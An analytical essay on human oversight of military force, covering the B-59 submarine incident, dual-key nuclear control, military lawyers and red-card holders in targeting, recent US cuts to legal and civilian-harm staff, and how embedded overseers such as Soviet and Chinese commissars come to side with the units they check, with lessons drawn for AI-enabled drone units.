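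Most other accounts depend on *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. Orlov led the boat's radio-intercept team and recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, was exhausted and could not reach Moscow. In Orlov's account, Savitsky summoned the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready, shouting that war might already have begun. Savitsky then consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

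The popular version adds a rule that a captain could fire the torpedo only if all three senior officers aboard agreed. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) includes this rule but warns that the details are controversial. According to Sullivan's *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba*, a newspaper report from a 2002 conference that Orlov attended, two of the three wanted to shoot and the third refused, which would mean that the political officer voted to fire. But Orlov's written account mentions no vote or unanimity rule, and it leaves out what Maslennikov advised.

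Other evidence points to rules that did not depend on a vote of three officers. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) compares two books based on interviews with the submariners. In one, the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi wrote that only a special order from the Minister of Defence could release the nuclear torpedoes. In the other, the retired American officer Peter Huchthausen imagined a conversation in which an admiral gives looser oral instructions, but later in the book a captain opens written orders that match Mozgovoi's version. The National Security Archive reported in 2012 that the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedoes if an American attack holed their boats.

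Witnesses also disagree about when the danger was greatest. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, placed it after B-59 had surfaced. In his account, from a 2012 interview reported by the National Security Archive (2022), low-flying American aircraft and searchlights convinced Savitsky that he was under attack. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the way down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still in the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

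Peace News summarises a slightly different version from the historian Serhii Plokhy, who used the memories of Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer, and Viktor Mikhailov, the navigator. Both men agreed with Orlov that Savitsky had ordered the torpedo made ready while the submarine was still submerged. In this version, after the submarine surfaced, Savitsky got below and gave the order again, the signalman got stuck behind him, and Arkhipov shouted down to stop the preparations. Ketov was on a different submarine, and Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov did not witness the exchange on the tower.

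Arkhipov witnessed the incident, but in a talk in Moscow he mentioned neither a rule of consent nor anything he had done himself. He described the blinding lights and gunfire, imagined how the captain might have ordered a dive, and then said only that "it became clear" that the aircraft was firing past the boat (Arkhipov, 1997, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*). He also resented the press coverage of the incident as an attack on the Soviet armed forces, so his silence is not strong evidence against the others' accounts.

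Burr and Blanton (2002) published Orlov's account in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* and noted that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky had given the order. Leonenko's and Mikhailov's memories have since made it more credible that he did. Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo, and Arkhipov probably helped to talk him out of using it. It is much more doubtful that Arkhipov had a formal veto, but Savitsky had reason to listen to him either way, because Arkhipov came from the brigade's headquarters and, according to Drent, was sharing command of the boat. If Ketov was right, Arkhipov had also seen something that Savitsky had missed.

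Burr and Blanton also relay a story from Huchthausen about another of the submarines, B-130. Its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. The weapon's security officer objected that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov then told his subordinates that he had never meant to use it. Huchthausen's novelistic style is a reason for caution, but the incident is plausible. An officer who oversees loyalty can make a captain want to look aggressive. In this case, the restraint came from a specialist concerned only with the weapon.

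### Why the keys held, and what AI-enabled units share

The nuclear record is a limited test of dual-key control. No Thor crew ever received a real order to launch, and Twigge and Scott found no suggestion that any RAF crew considered firing without the Americans, so the dual key never had to stop a partner determined to launch alone. It was, however, used daily for several years without becoming an empty formality, and the conditions that made this possible are fairly clear.

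With only 60 missiles to control, the United States could station officers at the launch sites with no more important duty. A force that launches thousands of cheap drones could not assign an officer to each one. Launch decisions were also rare, so a slow, formal procedure did not hinder anyone. But Avengers can identify an enemy asset about every 50 seconds, day and night. If each one required a second consent, the overseer would be under great pressure to agree by habit.

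Control through physical possession partly carries over to AI-enabled units. An inspector can keep a drone's warhead or battery locked up until launch, just as the United States once planned to keep Thor's warheads in storage. After launch, the drone is out of the inspector's custody, as the Genie rocket would have been, and jamming may prevent anyone from recalling it. Targeting software is harder to control this way. A second authority could lock the unit out of the software, but the unit could still fire its artillery and choose targets by older methods.

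The separate organisation is the easiest condition to reproduce, at least technically. The American officer at a Thor site took orders from his own superiors, and the RAF could not dismiss him. A state could give an overseer of drones the same independence. But the two governments shared control of Thor because each needed the other. The Americans supplied the warheads, and the British supplied the bases and crews. An inspectorate inside one state has no such bargaining power against its own army, and would keep its key only as long as the government wanted it to.

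Some decisions in AI-enabled units resemble nuclear ones. For instance, removing the requirement that an operator approve each attack is a rare decision with large consequences, and a force can usually wait hours or days for an answer. A dual key, perhaps enforced by a software lock, suits that decision much better than it suits the thousands of individual attacks that may follow.

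## Military lawyers and other overseers inside the targeting process

In an air campaign, commanders approve strikes every day, and most of the people who check those strikes can object but cannot block them. The main overseer is the legal adviser. Coalitions add red-card holders, who can refuse a strike, and the United States has added staff who study harm to civilians.

### One strike from nomination to approval

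Suppose a US-led coalition is fighting an armed group, and an intelligence cell believes the group keeps rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town. There is a clinic across the road. The case is invented, but the steps broadly follow American targeting doctrine.

The cell nominates the warehouse as a target. Analysts build a folder with imagery, a summary of the intelligence and an account of what the enemy would lose. They check the area against the no-strike list, which names protected sites such as hospitals, and find the clinic on it. Planners choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians the blast might kill. A targeting board with members from the operations, intelligence and legal staffs reviews the folder and makes a recommendation. A commander with the authority to approve such strikes then decides.

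The legal adviser can advise at any of these points. Analysts may ask her early whether a warehouse that also holds flour counts as a military objective. She normally reviews the whole folder before the board meets, and she or a colleague is available when the commander decides. She asks whether the staff has taken feasible precautions to spare civilians, and whether the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage. She also checks the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may shoot, because a strike so close to a clinic may need a more senior commander's approval.

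Most of what a military lawyer sees is the staff's account of the target. She may watch video of trucks unloading, but not know who told the analysts that the crates held rockets. If that informant was wrong, the strike can kill people who had nothing to do with the war, even if her legal reasoning is faultless.

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Defense Department's internal watchdog, found that the Joint Staff had not set a common standard for how confident an approving officer must be to treat a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that its task had only been to standardise the vocabulary. A lawyer who moves between headquarters may therefore find that evidence accepted at one is not enough at another.

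Some headquarters also use a red team, a group that looks for flaws in a plan and for other explanations of the evidence. It might ask whether the trucks belong to a bakery. This helps the lawyer, who can judge the law but is often badly placed to judge the intelligence.

### When the adviser objects

If the adviser says that the planned bomb would do too much damage to the clinic, the staff will often change the plan. They can use a smaller bomb or wait until the clinic closes for the night. In 2017, General John Hyten, who then commanded US nuclear forces, described how a similar exchange with the President would go. According to Just Security's *Can We Do This?*, he told reporters that he would tell the President an order was illegal, the President would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options.

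But the commander may insist on the original bomb. The adviser cannot veto his decision, and he is responsible for what follows. American military law does, however, let her contact the lawyer at the next higher headquarters directly, and that lawyer can raise the matter with the commander's superior. Her objection may also become evidence against the commander in a later investigation, which gives a careful commander a reason to listen.

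More lawyers usually review larger operations. A president who wants to use force typically asks a combatant command for a concept of operations, which describes the mission and the forces it needs. According to a Just Security article on the US strikes on boats in the Caribbean, several legal reviews may follow, and the legal adviser's office at the National Security Council has historically brought the relevant lawyers together.

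US strikes on boats suggest that military lawyers can do little to restrain a determined government. In September 2025, the United States began attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs. Common Dreams, citing NBC News, says that Colonel Paul Meagher, the senior military lawyer at Southern Command, had raised legal concerns in August and that officials sidelined him. The strikes had killed more than 80 people by the time of the report. The Pentagon denied that its lawyers had raised such concerns, and the administration maintains that the country is in an armed conflict with drug cartels.

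The administration also had a legal opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. A retired senior military lawyer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this office often acts without consulting the services' top lawyers, who have more experience with targeting and the law of war. If NBC's account is right, Meagher objected early enough and to the right people. He was overruled because officials preferred the opinion of more senior lawyers, and nobody outside the executive branch had to approve the strikes before they began.

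### The red card

Suppose the coalition's headquarters assigns the warehouse to a Danish jet. Jacobsen and Andersen (2019), in *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare*, explain that the national red-card team must approve a target before that nation's aircraft strikes it. A summary of their work by Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research project, describes a red-card holder supported by legal and intelligence experts. The team considers whether it may strike the target, whether it wants to, and whether it can with the means available.

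The coalition commander cannot overrule the Danish red-card holder, who answers to his own government, which lent the aircraft. The red-card holder therefore has a true veto, as the British did with their key to the Thor missile.

The veto covers only Danish forces. The coalition can assign the warehouse strike to an American crew, so a Danish refusal keeps Denmark out of the strike but may not protect the people in the clinic. The red-card holder also enforces a national mandate, which can be stricter than the law. He may reject a lawful target because his parliament never agreed to that kind of attack, or accept a doubtful one because his government is eager to be useful to its allies.

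Commanders may also have very little time to check a coalition target. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander with ninety seconds to approve a target recommended by a partner's AI, and a legal officer with thirty seconds to advise him. The commander has to ask whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own. The article proposes a script of five questions for the legal officer, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI and whether Australian rules permit the strike regardless of the partner's standard. The script would make the advice more consistent, but it would not give the legal officer a veto.

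### A separate professional line

American law tries to protect the advice of military lawyers, because a lawyer who depended entirely on the commander for her career would be a poor check on him. According to FindLaw's *10 U.S.C. § 7037*, nobody in the Defense Department may interfere with the independent legal advice that the Army's top lawyer, the Judge Advocate General, gives to the service's leaders or that Army lawyers in units give to their commanders. Similar statutes cover the other services and the legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

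The Army statute also tries to protect the choice of the top lawyer. The Secretary of the Army has to make sure that a board of officers has recommended the candidate. But nothing in the ban on interference makes a commander follow the advice. Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can’t Defend Rule of Law*, argues that institutional impediments keep lawyers in tactical units from acting as bulwarks against misuse of the military. (JAG, for judge advocate general, is the common name for an American military lawyer.)

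Israel separates its military lawyers from the chain of command more sharply than the United States does. Its Military Advocate General is a major general under the chief of the general staff, but on legal matters is subject only to the law, with guidance from the civilian attorney general. The lawyers who advise on operations belong to the Advocate General's corps, and the commanders they advise cannot tell them what the law is. The Israeli military has described the corps' legal rulings as binding on commanders, so on paper they are closer to a veto than American legal advice is.

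The same office also decides whether to prosecute soldiers, so an Advocate General may have to investigate a strike that her own staff approved. Israeli human-rights groups have long argued that she cannot do this impartially.

### Pressure on American military lawyers

Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force in February 2025. According to Defense One (2026), he called them "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief", and a month later commissioned his personal lawyer into the Navy's legal corps. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once headed the Office of Legal Counsel, gives a slightly different account in Executive Functions' *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department*, writing that Hegseth fired the top Army and Air Force lawyers and made clear that he would replace the Navy's acting top lawyer. *Can We Do This?* adds that the new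 Army and Air Force heads were less experienced National Guard lawyers, and that Hegseth defied the statutory process for selecting them.

In March 2026 Hegseth ordered a review of all the services' legal offices. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), he argued that over more than 20 years they had become "bloated, duplicative" and had muddied lines of authority. The services had 45 days to decide which work needed a uniformed lawyer and another six months, until about the end of October, to make the changes. The order, a Department of Defense memorandum, keeps uniformed lawyers for the "war fight" and gives non-operational work to the civilian general counsels' offices.

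On paper, this division could help the targeting process by reserving uniformed lawyers for the work where their training matters most. Critics doubt that this is the purpose. One, Sean Timmons, told Federal News Network (2026) that the aim was to thin out the ranks and get people to retire. Military lawyers who spoke to Defense One (2026) were sceptical of Hegseth's message and its timing, during a war with Iran. If experienced lawyers do leave, headquarters will have fewer people able to tell a general that his target is unlawful.

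Hegseth has also changed who reviews the military legal system. In 2025 he disbanded a panel of 13 independent experts that reported to Congress. He announced its replacement in May 2026, according to Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026). The Pentagon's general counsel oversees the new panel, which reports to Hegseth. He says it will cut bureaucracy and help commanders "lead decisively". Ira Rushing, a lawyer in the Mississippi National Guard, agrees that the system needs reform and points to backlogs of a year or more at the boards that review discharges and correct records. But Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force general and lawyer, says Hegseth has offered no evidence that lawyers get in the way of battlefield decisions.

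The administration has sent military lawyers to work as immigration judges and federal prosecutors. *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026) puts the number at roughly 600, while *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (Novelly, 2026) refers to dozens. In June, Republican lawmakers removed a proposed limit on the practice. It is unclear how many of these lawyers would otherwise have been advising on operations.

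In July the Chairman's legal adviser, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, announced that he would retire nearly a year early. Rutledge (2026), in *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*, reports that Widmar gave personal reasons and that current and former officials called the departure a break with precedent. These facts alone are weak evidence of pressure.

Goldsmith argues more broadly that firing or sidelining a few lawyers warns the rest. This is plausible but hard to measure, since a lawyer who softens her advice to protect her career will not record that she did so. The statutory ban on interference remains in force, but so far it has protected an adviser's right to speak much better than her job afterwards.

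### The Israeli Advocate General's resignation

Major General Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, Israel's Military Advocate General, resigned on 31 October 2025 over a leaked video that appeared to show reservists abusing a Palestinian detainee at the Sde Teiman military detention camp. Israeli television had broadcast the video in August 2024. In her resignation letter, she admitted approving its release and wrote that she had wanted to counter false propaganda against the military's law-enforcement bodies, which politicians and protesters were attacking for investigating the soldiers.

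Defence Minister Israel Katz said that someone who spread a blood libel against Israeli soldiers was unfit to wear the uniform. Police arrested Tomer-Yerushalmi within days on suspicion of offences including breach of trust and obstruction of justice. They were also examining whether her office had misled the Supreme Court about the source of the leak. Katz then chose her successor, Itay Offir.

The government had good reason to want her removed. A chief prosecutor who secretly releases evidence from an ongoing case damages that case, and misleading a court would be worse. Her defenders point out that the pressure on her office began before the leak. When military police came to detain the suspects in July 2024, a crowd including members of parliament broke into the camp. Human-rights groups, by contrast, complained that she prosecuted too few soldiers.

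The affair is only indirect evidence about legal advice on strikes, because the dispute was over a prosecution. But the Advocate General was responsible for both the advice and the prosecution. An Advocate General who loses standing for prosecuting soldiers, or for how she defended the prosecution, also loses some of her authority over targeting.

### Civilian-harm staff and the May 2026 review

A legal adviser asks whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable, but she may have no way to tell whether the estimate is reliable. In August 2022 the Pentagon published a plan to improve this, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. Under the plan, commands took on staff to study the civilians around potential targets, assess reports of casualties and pass on the lessons, but these staff had no veto. In the warehouse case, one of them might warn the board that recent strikes in the same town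 had killed more people than the planners predicted.

A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence supported the commands. It had 40 civilian staff at one point and gave basic training to 212 people from the commands and other agencies, according to a July article in The Intercept (2026). Federal law requires the Pentagon to run the centre and to have a policy on civilian casualties.

The Inspector General's report of 13 May 2026 describes a programme whose progress was slow and then reversed. Its main finding is that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four, although an appendix counts six and five. The department had completed none of them by the plan's deadline at the end of September 2025.

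Some of the delay came before any cuts. Fourteen or fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people. The senior steering committee did not say who was responsible for each action until December 2024, two years into the plan, and had no reliable way to track progress. Officials refused the evaluators' requests to watch the committee at work and to use its tracking tool. A database meant to record civilian harm in a standard form was officially on schedule for October 2025, but users who tested it found it unusable.

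The reversal began in February 2025. The acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed to eliminate the centre or shrink it drastically, and in May the department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring it. Hegseth had announced no decision on the proposals by April 2026, but parts of the department acted anyway. The Army stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors, the steering committee stopped meeting, and commands moved many of their civilian-harm staff to other work. An official at one command said it had largely shed its people and responsibilities by March 2025.

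The Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own casualty policy, which federal law requires. Staff at the commands and the Joint Staff warned of more civilian deaths, as well as failed strikes, wasted munitions and damaged alliances. The Inspector General asked for a plan to ensure compliance. Elbridge Colby, the Under Secretary for policy, answered that the department already complied, because it had named a responsible official and the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan, but said the centre and the policy should reflect "current leadership's priorities" and that reviews of both were under way. The Inspector General did not accept his answer and left the recommendation open.

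Critics thought the report too mild. Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader at a hearing that it was "in violation of the law right now" (Army Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*). The centre's former chief of harm assessments called the report a "whitewash" in The Intercept (2026). An analysis in Just Security notes that the administration had dismissed the previous inspector general and that his successor's past links to the administration raised doubts about the office's independence. Even so, the report is unflattering to the department's leaders and gives a detailed account of lost staff and funding.

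Colby's reply shows that a law requiring an overseer can guarantee little oversight. The department can claim to obey the law because the centre exists and employs people, but a former official told The Intercept that the remaining staff cannot see what is happening in operations.

The loss of these staff matters most when a strike goes wrong. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Military Times, reporting on a congressional hearing in September, said that US investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, but that the Pentagon had not released their findings. The school had once been inside a naval compound, but a wall had separated the two for about a decade, and the school had its own website. Someone who studies the civilians near a target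 is supposed to find such things out. There is no public evidence that the staff cuts or AI caused the strike. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told the hearing that the military now has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to such errors.

### What a lawyer can do that a political officer cannot

A legal adviser can object to an order from the ruler himself, which a political officer, who is there on the ruler's behalf, cannot easily do. The lawyer can also give reasons that a court or an allied government could test later. Because she works from the target folder, she can tell the commander how to change a strike to make it lawful.

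A military lawyer has no special standing to oppose a plan that is lawful but foolish. A Chinese commissar can oppose such a plan on political grounds and vote against it in committee. A commander who ignores the commissar may also hurt his own chances of promotion, whereas an American legal adviser can do little to a commander who ignores her.

A company's political officer eats with the soldiers and hears their complaints, while American Army lawyers usually serve at brigade headquarters or above. If the operators in a drone company got into the habit of approving targets without looking at them, a political officer would have a fair chance of noticing, but might see nothing wrong with it. A lawyer would know it was wrong, but might not hear about it until after a bad strike.

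## How serving in a unit erodes an overseer's independence

A political officer learns what soldiers are doing because he lives among them, but living among them can also make him less willing to act on what he learns. This is a form of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those he oversees. Capture can happen without bribery, and without the overseer ever deciding to change sides. He can arrive determined to be strict and, six months later, be telling his superiors to leave the unit alone.

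### From stranger to advocate

Suppose a defence ministry inspector, whose agreement a drone company needs before each launch, moves into the company's dugout for a six-month tour.

Suppose a shell hits the dugout in an overseer's second week with a unit, and a mechanic drags him out. He already eats and sleeps beside these people, and now he owes one of them his life. Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, partly explains how this affects his independence. People draw some of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, so they tend to favour other members. Even a trivial grouping can have this effect. In an early experiment, Tajfel and his colleagues told schoolboys in Bristol that they were dividing them by which of two abstract painters they preferred. The boys then gave more money to anonymous members of their own group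 than to the others, although they gained nothing by it. An overseer under shellfire has far stronger reasons to feel that he belongs. The experiment is good evidence that his sympathies will shift, but poor evidence of how far, because giving away small sums is very different from hiding a death.

The inspector also depends on the company for information. Only the operators can tell him why a video feed froze, or whether a drone that flew off course had done it before. If he reports them for something trivial, they will often answer only the exact question he asks and leave out the rest of what they know.

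The overseer also wants the unit's good opinion, and he needs it to do his job. Allen and colleagues mention that many officers and men disliked Soviet political officers of the Second World War era, thinking they lacked courage or cared more about protocol than about what worked. People do not confide in an overseer with that reputation. The obvious way to avoid it is to share the unit's risks and let small breaches of the rules pass. But each breach he ignores makes the next one harder to report, because he would have to explain why he had said nothing before.

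By the third month, the inspector has started to want what the company wants. Researchers on military cohesion distinguish social cohesion, which is unit members' liking for each other, from task cohesion, which is their shared commitment to the job. Liking the operators makes the inspector reluctant to get them into trouble. Commitment to the job makes him want strikes to succeed, and he may find this harder to notice because it feels like doing his work well.

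Cohen (2025), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, describes this pressure in a fictional scene loosely based on his own observations and another officer's published experiences. A military lawyer on deployment is woken after three hours of sleep and runs to the operations centre, where a screen shows a man standing near a small building. After four months of work to find him, well over a hundred people have a personal stake in his death. The commander asks her, "Can I kill him?" She thinks the answer is no, because the man is too close to the building. But he is almost far enough away, and if she says yes, everyone in the room will think she is "one of us".

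The lawyer in the scene has to disappoint a room full of tired people who have done nothing wrong, though nobody threatens her or gives her an order. Cohen, who served as an army engineer officer before law school, offers the scene as an illustration. It makes the pressure easy to understand, but it can't show how often real lawyers give in.

In the fifth month the inspector notices that the operators have begun approving targets after a glance. He tells himself that they are exhausted and that he will raise it when the offensive is over. Then the ministry asks him whether his approvals are worth the delay they cause. He writes back that this is the best company he has seen and that it could manage without his approvals. He may be right, since he knows the company better than anyone at the ministry. But his superiors cannot tell from his letter whether the company is that good or he has grown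 fond of it.

Serving in a unit does not always erode an overseer's independence. People belong to several groups at once, and an overseer may care a great deal about his standing as an engineer or a lawyer. A unit can also adopt its overseer's standards, and the two will then get on well without the overseer having given up his independence. It is hard to tell from outside whether the unit or the overseer has changed, and this problem recurs throughout the longest scholarly debate about military overseers.

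### Rivals or allies in the Soviet army

During the Cold War, Western scholars disagreed about whether Soviet political officers and commanders were opponents. *The Soviet Army and the Communist Party* (Kolkowicz, 1966) described the army and the party as two institutions in conflict. Under Stalin, the party dominated the army through elaborate controls and indoctrination. The struggle for power after his death weakened those controls. Meanwhile, officers were turning from expendable commanders into technical experts whom the party needed to run its complicated new weapons. If this is right, political officers remained on the party's side of a real conflict even while serving in army units.

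Some of the evidence came from the party's own publications. Kolkowicz's *A General and the Apparatchiks* (1966) retells the case of Major General Rogatiuk, whose professional and private conduct had brought him into conflict with the party. The party tried him for "uncommunist" behaviour in a ritual meant to humiliate him, then published the story in the Soviet Union as a warning to other officers. RAND's *Political controls in the Red Army; professional autonomy versus political integration* (1966) adds that commanders had to take criticism from civilian party officials, political assistants and even their own subordinates. Party leaders knew that this hurt morale and efficiency, but accepted the harm to keep detailed control.

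The Rogatiuk case suggests that the party thought other officers needed a warning. But a party chooses such stories for their effect, and nobody published the matters that a commander and his political deputy settled privately. A scholar who relied on the published stories would therefore overestimate how often the two fought.

Colton (1979), in *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that the party organs in the army had few of the attributes of an effective means of control, and that commissars and their successors acted as allies of the commanders. In his view, the army stayed loyal because its interests overlapped with the party's. He drew on a survey of the military press, some of the party and government press, and the memoirs of wartime commanders. He also examined Stalin's purge of the military and found, according to the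 summary by Perlmutter and LeoGrande (1982) in *The Party in Uniform*, that the party's control apparatus and the professional officers suffered equally.

The equal losses in the purge suggest that Stalin didn't trust his commissars to watch his commanders, since he might otherwise have spared more of them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because his purges also killed many party officials who had nothing to do with the army, and he may simply have suspected everyone. The memoirs were published under Soviet censorship, so a general would have had trouble publishing a memory of his commissar as an informer or a coward. Some of Colton's sources therefore probably hide the conflict, while Kolkowicz's probably exaggerate it.

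William Odom, a US Army officer and Soviet specialist, thought that Kolkowicz and Colton had both started from the wrong premise. Kolkowicz assumed that professionalism and political control were opposed, so that more of one meant less of the other. In Perlmutter and LeoGrande's account, Odom instead saw the army as an administrative arm of the party and thought that officers and party officials shared the same elitism and nationalism. He saw their quarrels over military policy as disputes within the party between people with different jobs. He thought Colton was still working with Kolkowicz's ideas, but less consistently, since Kolkowicz had at least accepted that the two sides were in conflict.

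Perlmutter and LeoGrande tried to reconcile the three scholars' accounts. Almost every important Soviet official was a party member, so officials settled serious disputes within the party. There was little conflict over ideology and much bargaining over ordinary policy, and in a crisis rival factions competed for the army's support. Each scholar had therefore described part of the relationship correctly. This seems sensible, but it mostly concerns leaders in Moscow. Generals and party secretaries could bargain over the budget while a political deputy in a distant regiment still had to decide whether to report his colonel for drinking.

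If Odom is right that the commander and the political officer wanted the same things from the beginning, the political officer had no independence for daily life in the unit to erode. *Samuel Huntington and Communist Civil-Military Relations* describes this agreement developing gradually. In the early 1920s the party did control its officers from outside, but the relationship became more symbiotic as Soviet officers absorbed the regime's values. In East Germany it was never very confrontational. The party would have called this a success, and a political officer who was friendly with commanders in such an army had not necessarily become less strict.

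Other evidence is more consistent with erosion. CIA's *Political Control of the Soviet Armed Forces* (1980) reported that placing political officers in the military had caused friction, but that mutual dependence between them and the commanders seemed to have eased it. Reppert (1991), in *Emerging Civil-Military Relations*, explains how alike the two had become. A commander's political deputy had graduated from an officer school, belonged to a branch such as armour, and received much of the same professional training as other officers in that branch. He might serve in tank units at company, battalion and then regimental level. He still belonged to an organisation that reported to the party outside military channels, but most of his working life resembled the commander's.

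The same organisation employed propagandists, who spread party doctrine and checked that people followed it. They belonged to no branch, served only at regiment level and above, and could move between tanks, infantry and engineers, or into civilian jobs. If serving with one kind of unit makes an overseer lenient, the deputies should have been slower to report misconduct than the propagandists. A historian with access to both groups' reports could test this, but would have to account for the deputies seeing more of the misconduct and having more to do.

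In July 1990 the political officers' own leaders suggested giving up part of their separate line. Nikolai Shlyaga, then second in command of the organisation that ran them, proposed that the deputies should confine themselves to political education, discipline and welfare. According to Reppert, this branch would apparently have cut its ties to the party's Central Committee and answered only to the Ministry of Defence. The proposal looks like large-scale capture, with the overseers asking to join the institution they oversaw, but a simpler explanation is that Shlyaga may have been trying to save their jobs. The party was losing its hold on the country, the army was about to shed 100,000 career officers, and political officers, who made up 12 per cent of the officer corps, were a tempting target.

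### Chinese officers who cross between tracks

Some Chinese officers serve as both commander and commissar at different points in their careers. Lim cites a 2021 analysis of past political commissars of the Chinese air force, which found that five had held senior command posts before taking the job and three went on to command the air force. Since 2014 the PLA has also pushed its political officers to learn more about fighting. Naval commissars must now study operations and pass exams in them.

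At the company level, the command and political tracks are close from the start. The political officers who lead companies often began on the command track, and Allen and colleagues found that they have usually had no formal training in political work. A new political instructor may therefore have spent years learning to think like a company commander without learning how to supervise one.

A commissar who has commanded a ship knows when a captain is making excuses, and a captain is more likely to take his objections seriously. But a commissar who hopes to command later has a reason not to become known as an informer, and one who has already commanded may excuse shortcuts he once took himself. The available evidence shows that officers move between the two roles, but it does not show that commissars who have done so are more lenient than those who have not.

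China hasn't applied the pattern uniformly either. In 2008 it appointed Liu Xiaojiang, who had spent 28 years in the army, as the navy's political commissar, and in 2012 it appointed Tian Xiusi, who had been in the army since 1968, as the air force's. They knew less about ships or aircraft than an insider would, and had fewer old friends in the service to protect.

Taiwan used both approaches, at least when Allen and colleagues wrote in 2013. Its army and navy commissars entered the field as cadets and stayed for their whole careers. The air force chose its commissars from among its pilots and moved them back and forth between the two roles, and a pilot's political experience counted heavily towards promotion. The comparison is of limited use because Taiwanese commissars no longer have much power over commanders. They can't interfere in operations, so it would be hard to tell a lenient commissar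 from a strict one.

### Bribes and factions are different problems

Recent purges in China have removed some of the country's most senior political officers, but they do not prove that overseers take on the loyalties of the units they serve in, because officers on the command side were purged too. In November 2024 the authorities accused Admiral Miao Hua, the head of the PLA's political work, of "serious violations of discipline", which the Washington Times (2025) noted is often a euphemism for corruption or for departing from the party's official positions. In October 2025 the defence ministry announced the expulsion of nine senior officers from the party and the military. They included Miao, his deputy He Hongjun, and the political commissars of the army and the navy. The other five came from the command side. In January 2026 the ministry said it was investigating two more senior generals,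 Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, both commanders.

Bribery would explain a political officer's corruption even if he did not identify with the unit he oversees. The PLA's political departments include the offices that manage officers' careers, so the people who run them can sell promotions from Beijing without ever having lived with soldiers in the field. Bribery and fellow feeling are almost substitutes, because people bribe an official when they do not expect him to help them otherwise, and an overseer who identifies with a unit will protect it without a bribe.

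Factional politics is harder to separate from shared identity, because factions often grow out of old friendships. Miao had served in the same army group in Fujian province as He Weidong and Lin Xiangyang, two of the commanders expelled with him. Their long service together may well have created their bond. But a faction looks after its members wherever they are posted, and a leader who wants to break it up can charge them with corruption whether or not they were more corrupt than anyone else.

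These explanations predict different behaviour. An overseer who sells favours will help whoever pays, including units he has never visited. A member of a faction will help his allies and may be harsh with everyone else. Shared identity should make an overseer lenient towards the unit he serves with, and more so the longer he stays. The Chinese announcements contain too little detail to sort the cases this way, and more than one explanation may apply to the same man.

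The expulsions are still relevant to the design of a second chain because they show that trouble can start at the top of the overseers' own organisation, far from any unit. A junior commissar who resists all pressure from his captain is of little use if the office that receives his report can be bribed.

### Lawyers who belong and doctors with two loyalties

Closeness to the unit can also be a strength. Laura Dickinson (2009) interviewed American military lawyers who had served with troops, and used ideas from organisational theory to examine when such lawyers help to produce lawful decisions on the battlefield. Belonging to the unit helped them to be heard. A commander will consult a lawyer he knows and trusts while the plan is still easy to change. If a lawyer appears only to say no, the staff are likely to stop telling her about meetings.

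Dickinson's evidence comes from interviews with the lawyers themselves. They are good witnesses to whether commanders listened to them, but much less reliable on whether their own advice had softened, because someone who has come to see things the unit's way will usually believe the unit is right. The interviews therefore support the claim that membership gives a lawyer influence, but they can't rule out that it also changes what she uses that influence for.

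Dickinson and Cohen also differ on who controls a lawyer's career. Dickinson puts more weight on the separate legal hierarchy that supports the lawyer. Cohen argues that commanders have disproportionate influence through the evaluations they write, and that they often want their lawyers to get them to "yes". Both could be right if the legal corps reads the commander's evaluation before deciding a lawyer's next posting. In Cohen's scene, the lawyer expects the commander to remember her answer when he writes her evaluation.

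Fear for one's career and a wish to belong are separate pressures, though both discourage an overseer from saying no. If commanders stopped writing the evaluations, a lawyer would have less to fear from refusing, but she would still have to refuse people she eats with and wants to be accepted by.

Military doctors face a similar problem, which medical ethicists call dual loyalty. A doctor owes care to the patient and service to the army, and the two can conflict. Suppose an exhausted soldier asks a battalion doctor to declare him unfit for the next patrol. If she agrees, someone else she knows has to go in his place. Her attachment to the unit may then bias her against his request.

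A more serious case arose after 2001, when American military psychiatrists and psychologists advised interrogators at Guantánamo Bay. In a 2005 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Gregg Bloche and Jonathan Marks reported a Pentagon official's argument that a doctor who helps with an interrogation is not acting as a physician and so has no physician's duty to the patient. An overseer who reasons this way can adopt a unit's goals without feeling that he has broken his own rules, because he has decided that they belong to a different job.

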